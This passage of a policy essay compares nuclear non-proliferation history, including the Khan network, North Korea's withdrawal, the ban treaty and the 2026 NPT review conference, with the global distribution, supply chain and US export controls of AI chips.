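Asterisk dates Israel's first bomb to 1967. Israel has never confirmed having one, and routinely says it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what "introduce" meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, suggested that an untested, unannounced weapon did not count.

The Johnson administration considered making the sale of fifty Phantom jets conditional on Israel's signing the NPT, but sold them without that condition. The following year Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reviewed the options and told Nixon that the United States would ideally stop Israel from having the bomb, but might settle for keeping the bomb from becoming an established international fact. Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met privately in September 1969. No official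 record of their conversation is public. Afterwards, Israel neither tested openly nor declared its weapons, and the United States stopped pressing it to sign the treaty and ended its inspection visits to the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

So Israel was hardly a victim of exclusion. It got many of the benefits of American protection without giving up its weapons, and its secrecy about them spared its neighbours from having to respond to a declared arsenal. It also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 to keep those countries from getting nuclear weapons too. According to Kristensen and Korda, construction intensified in 2025 at a new site near Dimona that may replace the old reactor.

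The arrangement has damaged the treaty. Arab governments signed on the same terms as everybody else and have asked for decades why Israel doesn't have to. The treaty's 2015 review conference failed because the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan followed India in staying out of the treaty and then in seeking the bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later led the country, said in the 1960s that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if necessary to match an Indian bomb. China helped Pakistan, but its route to highly enriched uranium began in the Netherlands.

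In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He copied centrifuge designs and learned which firms made the parts. After he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, Pakistani agents bought components from those and similar firms, often piece by piece. Export officials were watching for complete enrichment plants and were slower to notice shipments of valves or special steel.

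By the late 1980s Khan was using the same contacts to sell. His network supplied centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and weapon-design documents to Libya. It traded through Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made many of Libya's components. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group, but the network also had participants in Switzerland and South Africa, which did. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

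Robichaud, in his essay for Asterisk, thinks export controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. He is right if the test is how many of Khan's customers got a bomb. Libya never came close, Iran still has no weapon, and North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium it produced itself. But Khan's sales did lasting damage by contributing to the crisis over Iran's nuclear program, which two wars have not settled. Iran's first-generation centrifuges, which the 2015 agreement limited, were a version of a Pakistani model that Khan had based on a Dutch design stolen from a European company in the 1970s.

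### North Korea, which joined and left

North Korea doesn't fit the idea that exclusion creates hold-outs, because it joined the NPT in 1985, when it wanted Soviet reactors. It admitted inspectors in 1992, and they soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice period ended.

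North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty, arguing that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already given the rest in 1993. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, 50% more than it has built.

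### States that gave up weapons or did without

South Africa's apartheid government, isolated abroad and worried about Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola, built six bombs. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and had them dismantled. The threat was fading as those forces left and the Cold War ended, and some observers suspect that his government also wanted to keep the bombs from its successor. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but de Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in 1993. Disarming gave the country a way back into normal diplomacy.

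Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic aid and security assurances. Russia gave Ukraine one of those assurances in 1994, then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it is hard to say whether keeping them would have protected it, but other governments can see that Russia's assurance did not.

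Less powerful countries could act for themselves, as those in Latin America did. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, five of the region's presidents called for a regional ban on nuclear weapons, and Mexico led the negotiations. The Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in February 1967, six months before the superpowers had a joint draft of the NPT. All 33 countries in the region eventually joined, with Cuba the last to sign, in 1995. States in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia later made similar agreements.

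The Latin American treaty has a protocol in which the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The non-aligned states asked for such a promise in the NPT but did not get one. All five nuclear-weapon states had ratified the protocol by 1979, some with reservations. China and France ratified it in 1974, when both still refused to join the NPT.

The zone was slow to restrain the two countries that mattered most, though. Argentina and Brazil both worked on uranium enrichment during the 1970s and 1980s, and the zone's treaty did not fully bind either of them until 1994. By then civilian governments had replaced the military ones, and the two countries had set up an agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The zone's treaty probably helped by giving them a regional agreement they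 could accept without first signing the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, but the change of governments and the end of their rivalry did more.

### The uranium producers

Some of the countries that nobody expected to build a bomb supplied uranium for other countries' bombs. Most of the uranium for the first American bombs came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, then a Belgian colony, and the Congolese had no say in the sale. Niger and Gabon later supplied France. Namibia's largest mine opened in 1976 under South African rule, and Britain bought uranium from it although the United Nations had declared it illegal to mine there without UN permission.

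These producers never had the influence of the reactor and centrifuge makers, even after independence. Uranium ore occurs in many places, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own mines. The ore is also useless for a weapon until someone enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor. A supplier gains a say in the rules only if its customers have few alternatives. Kazakhstan now mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, but a buyer it refused could still turn to Canada, Namibia or Australia.

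### Article VI and the ban treaty

The non-nuclear majority's main grievance is that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, the disarmament commitment in Article VI. Warhead numbers have fallen more than this complaint suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 warheads at the end of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia now have 10,462, a fall of more than four-fifths. But these cuts came mostly from bilateral deals that other countries had no part in, and the number of usable warheads worldwide is now rising. It grew by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, although some of that increase reflects revised estimates. In a SIPRI press release, Hans Kristensen describes the nuclear powers as sidelining their disarmament commitments or even walking away from them.

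The NPT was due to run for only 25 years, so the non-nuclear states could apply pressure by threatening to let it lapse. They gave up that threat in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. In return they got a set of disarmament principles, a commitment to finish a test-ban treaty and a resolution on the Middle East.

Many of them then wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and 122 states voted for it on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans making, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and the same rules apply to every member. It came into force in January 2021. In September 2025, the share of the world's countries that had signed or joined it rose above half, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses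 Majority Threshold* (2025) reported. It now has 75 full members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban treaty. India's absence is telling because the treaty removes the distinction between two classes of state that India has complained about since 1968. *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* states that India took no part in the negotiations and is therefore not bound by the result. India prefers a disarmament agreement that includes all the armed states. That is a reasonable position, but it also lets India keep its arsenal until China, Pakistan and the United States all agree to give up theirs.

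Most countries under another state's nuclear protection also stay out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), a survey sympathetic to the treaty, counts 33 of these "umbrella" states, 29 of them in Europe. It finds that 33 of Europe's 47 countries oppose the treaty, while all 54 in Africa support it. The ability to build a bomb explains little of this split. Ireland and Austria, which support the treaty and are not in NATO, are as capable of building one as many of the opponents.

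Opponents argue that the ban treaty is divisive and could undermine the NPT, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. There is little sign of that so far. No country has left the NPT for the newer treaty, and the final draft at the 2026 NPT conference still mentioned the ban. However, the ban has not removed any warheads.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up, presided. The conference adopted a declaration attacking the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). It also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News,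 *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian, said the 1953 British test in South Australia had blinded her father (Democracy Now!, *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty*, 2026). Neither Britain nor Australia has joined the treaty.

### The failed review conference of 2026

The NPT's members had met in New York for four weeks that spring. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the final breakdown largely to one line saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and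 Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet saw no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision.

By then the text had little left on disarmament. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists provisions that were removed or weakened, including those on a successor to New START, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. The negotiators also dropped a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected.

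The non-nuclear majority won one argument, over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The United States tried to delete support for the treaty from the draft, but so many countries resisted that the language stayed in. However, the draft contained no commitment to resume arms control negotiations. Six countries that campaign for disarmament, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained afterwards that they had been flexible and the nuclear powers had not. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

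The non-nuclear majority did not cause any of the last three failures at NPT review conferences. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over the Middle East, Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian power plant it had occupied, and the 2026 talks broke down between the United States and Iran. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but do little to carry it out.

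### How much did exclusion cost?

On one reading, leaving states out did little harm. Kennedy had warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but half a century later only four countries outside the recognised five have nuclear weapons. Those four have about 510 warheads, 5 percent of the world's usable total. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and countries that once refused to join, such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, later did so as non-nuclear-weapon states.

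The opposing view is that much of the danger lies with the four, in ways a warhead count doesn't measure. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, in the two countries' most serious fighting in decades. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional, but Perry World House notes how quickly it escalated. Pakistan was also the source of the worst known leak of nuclear technology to other countries.

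But India armed because it feared China, Pakistan because it feared India, and Israel because it feared its neighbours. Being left out of the drafting doesn't explain their decisions, since taking part would not have removed those fears. North Korea was already in the treaty when its violations began. A credible guarantee might have helped with India, but Rusk would not risk a nuclear war to get India's signature, and in 1968 the superpowers had some reason to think the risk too great. Forty years later, when India already had nuclear weapons, the suppliers gave it much of what it wanted.

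The treaty has lost legitimacy, but this has not led the non-nuclear majority to leave it or build weapons, since most of them never wanted any. It has made some states less willing to accept new commitments that the nuclear powers ask for. About 140 states have accepted the IAEA's stricter voluntary inspections, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Brazil cites the lack of disarmament, and Egypt cites Israel's exemption. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 conference that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless.

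An AI agreement could probably start without most governments, as the NPT did. It would have trouble with them later, when technical change made stricter rules necessary and the founding states needed voluntary cooperation from countries that had never had a say. A capable state with a dangerous rival would be a problem from the beginning. Other countries' signatures did not make India feel safe from China, and an AI agreement that did not address such a state's main fear would give it little reason to limit its own AI development.

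## AI chips: which countries make them, own them and host them

Nearly every nuclear warhead belongs to the government that built it. AI chips are harder to assign to a country. An American company can own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to a French developer, which gives three governments some claim to regulate them. The factories and suppliers behind the chips are also spread across several countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activities on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activities on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

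A country's share of AI compute depends on whether one counts the chips on its territory or the chips owned by companies based there.

### Where the chips are

The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and was 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a report from Taiwan, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

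Epoch calculates these shares mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so almost all of them must cross a border to be used outside Taiwan. Epoch adds an estimate of China's own production. China's share would be about 18 percent if Epoch only counted chips, but China relies more than the United States on weaker chips.

Customs records are less useful when traders lie about what they ship. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

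Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. That may be too high. The forecast expects Europe's known AI data centres to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and would end it with about 66 at the forecast's growth rate, which would put Europe at 3 percent. The list of European sites is incomplete, though, so the real share could be higher than 3 percent.

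This leaves about 13 percent for everyone else, including Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and the Gulf states. The Gulf states plan to build much more. The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has announced three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts. Together these would equal more than a quarter of the world's capacity at the start of 2026. But Europe 2031 forecasts around 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, and the Gulf projects would be only 2 percent of that. The projects may also be late. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

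An older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, put the United States at about 75 percent and China at 15. It was based on a list of computing clusters found in public sources, so part of the apparent decline in China's share since then comes from a change of method. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries in Epoch's data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and little information comes out of China. Some real decline is still likely, since China's share has also fallen in Epoch's separate estimates of chip ownership.

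### Five American companies own most of them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners.

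To get these figures, Epoch first uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied. It then estimates how many each owner has, using capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. It converts chip models into H100-equivalents by comparing their specified peak speeds, which can differ a lot from their speeds on real work.

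The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which would add little to the world total but could raise China's share substantially. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The world total was about 20 million. Including the median estimate would raise China's share from about 5 percent to about 8 percent, and including the highest would raise it to about 13 percent. Smuggling may therefore account for much of the difference between China's share by ownership and its share by location.

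Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allow. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates too. The chips are owned by foreign companies and located outside China, so none of these counts includes them in China's total, although Chinese developers use them.

SpaceX's two Colossus data centres in Tennessee had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding them to the holdings of the five big companies raises the American share slightly, to about 74 percent, when owners are grouped by headquarters. China's share is still just over 5 percent. The remaining 21 percent belongs to smaller cloud companies and other buyers. Some of them, such as CoreWeave, are also American, so 74 percent is a minimum.

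The companies that build the most advanced models are often not the ones that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google, its parent |
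| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX, its parent |

These five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of all the AI compute sold by then. Some of the chips sold were not yet running, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five still probably used less than half of the compute in operation. The rest is used to run other companies' models, recommend videos and advertisements, or do scientific work.

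Compute can also pass from one developer to another while the chips stay where they are. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX.

Private ownership distinguishes AI chips from nuclear weapons. A president who agreed to limit AI training would have to impose the limit on companies, some of which could challenge it in court, whereas one who agrees to cut warheads gives an order to the armed forces. Concentrated ownership would help with enforcement, however, because a regulator could learn about most large training runs from a handful of cloud companies.

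### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch's researchers followed the construction of Horinger in satellite images. Work crews began clearing the land in October 2023. The researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because the spinning fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the image. They estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment, and its compute from company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. Outsiders can therefore get a fair idea of a large data centre's size without the owner's help, but they cannot see which chips are inside, so an estimate like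 this could be badly wrong.

China has plenty of electricity, but its chips use more of it for the same amount of computing. Horinger needs 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kilowatts for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. For the same reason, China's share of world compute is 11.5 percent when measured in gigawatts, more than twice its share in H100-equivalents.

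Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

### From design to data centre

American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest for themselves. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, mostly from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the United States' share of the market at this stage at 85 percent and China's at 5 percent. It also lists Arm, a British company with a Japanese parent, which licenses processor designs.

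Other companies make Nvidia's chips, using light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print with it. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and an American subsidiary of ASML developed their light source. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031, few enough for an inspector to keep a list of them.

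Even a chip factory with ASML's machines would soon have to stop without Japanese supplies. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which chip patterns are printed, and the two largest producers of silicon wafers are Japanese. Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply the coating and develop the pattern.

Fabrication is the most concentrated step. Stanford HAI finds that one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's US expansion began production in 2025, but most fabrication still takes place in Taiwan.

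An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Much of the Korean output goes to Taiwan, where TSMC puts the memory and processor in one package. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's share of South Korea's chip exports is growing as demand for AI chips rises.

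Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the steps that limited AI chip production in 2025. As a memory producer, South Korea was arguably as much of a chokepoint that year as ASML and TSMC, which get most of the attention in discussions of chip chokepoints.

### China's own chips

Huawei designs the Ascend chips that China uses in place of Nvidia's. Measured by rated computing power, it overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute during 2025, after tighter American export rules interrupted Nvidia's sales. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of compute in 2026 will be roughly one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia's.

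Memory is the main reason Huawei produces so much less compute than Nvidia. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. But Nvidia is also improving its chips faster, and by 2028 it should get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times. The two gaps multiply, so Huawei would produce about a hundredth of Nvidia's compute in 2028 if it had only Chinese memory. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only about 11 percent.

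These forecasts assume that Huawei remains limited to its present manufacturing processes, which are several years behind TSMC's. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits on top of one another, but the first Ascend chip to use this method is not due until 2030. A Chinese breakthrough in EUV lithography would also undermine the forecasts.

China is therefore in no position to supply other countries. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put its plans for sales abroad on hold. In the 1970s, by contrast, Brazil could buy enrichment and reprocessing plants from West Germany even though the United States did not want it to have them. For now, a country that cannot buy American AI chips has no other source of AI chips in quantity. It would have to rent compute abroad, smuggle chips or do without.

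China's weakness also gives it a reason to bargain. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. In Verdier's terms, the suppliers could offer China access to chips as a reward or threaten to withhold it as a sanction. That access becomes less valuable to China as Chinese chips improve and as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

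### Are chips easier to control than nuclear goods?

Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use nuclear item, but one to three at many steps in making AI chips. The difference affects who can spoil an agreement. If 59 companies make a valve, a ban works only if all of their governments enforce it, and Abdul Qadeer Khan's buyers took advantage of that. If only one company makes a lithography machine, its government can enforce or undermine a ban alone. No single valve maker has that much power, because the others can usually manage without it.

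Belfield's comparison probably overstates slightly how much more concentrated the supply of chips is than the supply of nuclear goods. Dual-use nuclear goods include items such as valves and special steel. Complete plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel would be a fairer match for an EUV machine, and the serious sellers of those plants all came from the seven countries whose governments met in London in 1975. The chip figures also apply only to the most advanced products. Many more companies can make older chips, and a determined government could connect more of them, as China does at Horinger, although this costs more and uses more electricity.

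Even so, a chip suppliers' club could be smaller than the London group. The United States and four of its allies or partners, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, control the scarce steps in chipmaking. The nuclear precedent fits badly here because the London group included the Soviet Union, which had as much reason as the United States to keep bombs from spreading, while China would be outside a chip club and subject to its rules. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and a club with that purpose would be unlikely to want China as a member.

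### How many states make up 90 percent?

The United States and China host about 82 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding all of Europe would bring the total to 87 percent, so if an agreement had to cover 90 percent, the three powers in the popular argument would fall just short. The number of individual states needed depends on how the other 18 percent is divided. Including the United States and China, the agreement would need six states if the next-largest hosts had 2 percent each, or ten if they had 1 percent each.

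A list of companies that together own 90 percent would be longer, because the five largest American owners, SpaceX and every company in China own only about 79 percent between them.

Counting chips by where their owners are headquartered gives the smallest number of states. The United States and China again start with 79 percent, but this count adds the chips of other American owners to the US share. If American companies own slightly more than half of the unassigned 21 percent, the two countries reach 90 percent.

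Three or four states hold at least 90 percent of nuclear warheads, depending on which warheads are counted. By Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates, Russia, the United States and China have about 91 percent of all warheads. They have slightly under 90 percent of the usable ones, and adding France brings the share above 90 percent.

| | AI compute by location | AI compute by owner's headquarters | Usable nuclear warheads |
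|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | At least 74% | 38% |
| China | About 10% | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | 6% |
| Europe (for warheads, France and Britain) | About 5% | Part of the remaining 21% | 5% |
| Russia | Part of the remaining 13% | Part of the remaining 21% | 45% |
| Everyone else | Part of the remaining 13% | Part of the remaining 21% | 5% |
| States needed for 90% | About six to ten | Possibly two | Four |

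The compute figures in the table come from different sources and dates, so a difference of a point or two between them means little.

Including supplier countries could add as many as four members: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. With all four, an agreement between the two countries where the main owners are based would need six members. An agreement based on where the chips are located would need about ten if the next-largest hosts had 2 percent each, or fewer if some of the suppliers were also among those hosts. An agreement to keep chips from an outsider for a few years might need only the cooperation of the United States and Taiwan. Over a longer period, the outsider could try to build its own factories, so Dutch and Japanese equipment and Korean memory would matter too.

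Taiwan is the most awkward of the four to include in a treaty. China claims it as a province, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign alongside it. The IAEA has found a way around this problem for nuclear inspections. Taiwan lost its place in the agency after Beijing took over China's seat at the UN, but the agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an arrangement that involves the United States. A similar arrangement for chip factories is conceivable, but those factories matter far more to China than Taiwan's reactors did.

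Ninety percent of the world's compute may not be enough either. The remaining tenth at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used for all its research, training and customers. Those chips are scattered among many owners and countries, and few buyers could assemble them in one place. But the amount is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

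### Russia, Britain and Europe

Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country, and the Soviet Union was one of the two countries that wrote the NPT, but Russia has only a small role in AI. It controls none of the scarce steps in chipmaking, no Russian company is among the large owners of AI chips, and Stanford HAI's comparison of selected countries that released notable AI models in 2025 does not include it. An AI agreement could start without Russia much more easily than the NPT could have, though Russia could still veto any enforcement through the UN Security Council.

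Britain is one of the three governments that keep the NPT's official papers, and it has about 2 percent of the world's usable warheads. Its position in AI depends almost entirely on whether chips are counted by user, owner or location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and used nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its American parent owns the chips. British law applies to the laboratory's London staff, but most of the hardware is probably outside Britain.

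Europe's claim to be a holder is weak. It hosts about the same share of compute as China owns, but Stanford HAI counts only 2 notable European models in 2025, against 30 from China and 50 from the United States. American cloud companies own some of the chips in Europe. France has the most ambitious plans, including a 1-gigawatt campus for Mistral, the leading French developer, expected in 2028 and funded partly with money from the United Arab Emirates. Europe 2031 forecasts that France could have more than a third of Europe's AI compute by 2031, but that on current policies the whole continent would have only slightly above 5 percent of the world total that year.

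In a more hopeful version of the scenario, Europe reaches 15 percent by 2031, partly by using its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips. That position is strong, but it depends mostly on one Dutch company, whose exports the Dutch government licenses. On present numbers, an AI agreement would need Dutch participation more than that of France or Britain, the two European countries with nuclear weapons.

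## US chip export controls: one government's list of who may buy

US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing AI has had to a non-proliferation regime. They aim to keep a scarce input away from certain countries, and in January 2025 they divided the world into three classes of buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, which are not based on a treaty, and has changed them so often that a country's position can improve or worsen within months.

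### October 2022 and the two allies it needed

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on one or the other, so the rule applied to processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

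Nvidia responded with versions for China that stayed under the limits, mainly because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which based the limits on processing power instead. The rule also required licences for exports to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. A companion rule extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

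The United States could restrict chips almost alone, but restricting chipmaking equipment was harder, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could take some of the business if only American manufacturers stopped selling to China. The nuclear suppliers had faced the same problem in 1975, when nobody wanted to lose contracts to France. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in Washington to introduce their own controls, though none of the three governments published the terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines. Neither country's rules named China. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines from China.

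### The three groups of the Diffusion Rule

President Biden's administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule went much further than restricting chip exports to China. It determined how many chips most countries could import, where companies could install them and how they had to guard them.

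The text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, created three groups:

- **Favoured partners.** Companies based in 18 places could buy chips for use there without a limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- **Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau.** BIS would normally refuse a licence. This group included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
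- **Everyone else.** BIS would normally grant licences until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

The rule placed each company in the same group as its ultimate parent's home country, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the restrictions by opening an office in France.

The favoured group included the foreign suppliers that matter most to chipmaking (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan) and ten of the European Union's 27 members. The other 17 fell into the middle group, along with India, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* puts that group at about 150 countries. According to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the 18 favoured countries had explicitly aligned themselves with American policy towards China. That may explain who got in, but it does not explain well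 why Poland, a NATO ally with American troops on its soil, was left out.

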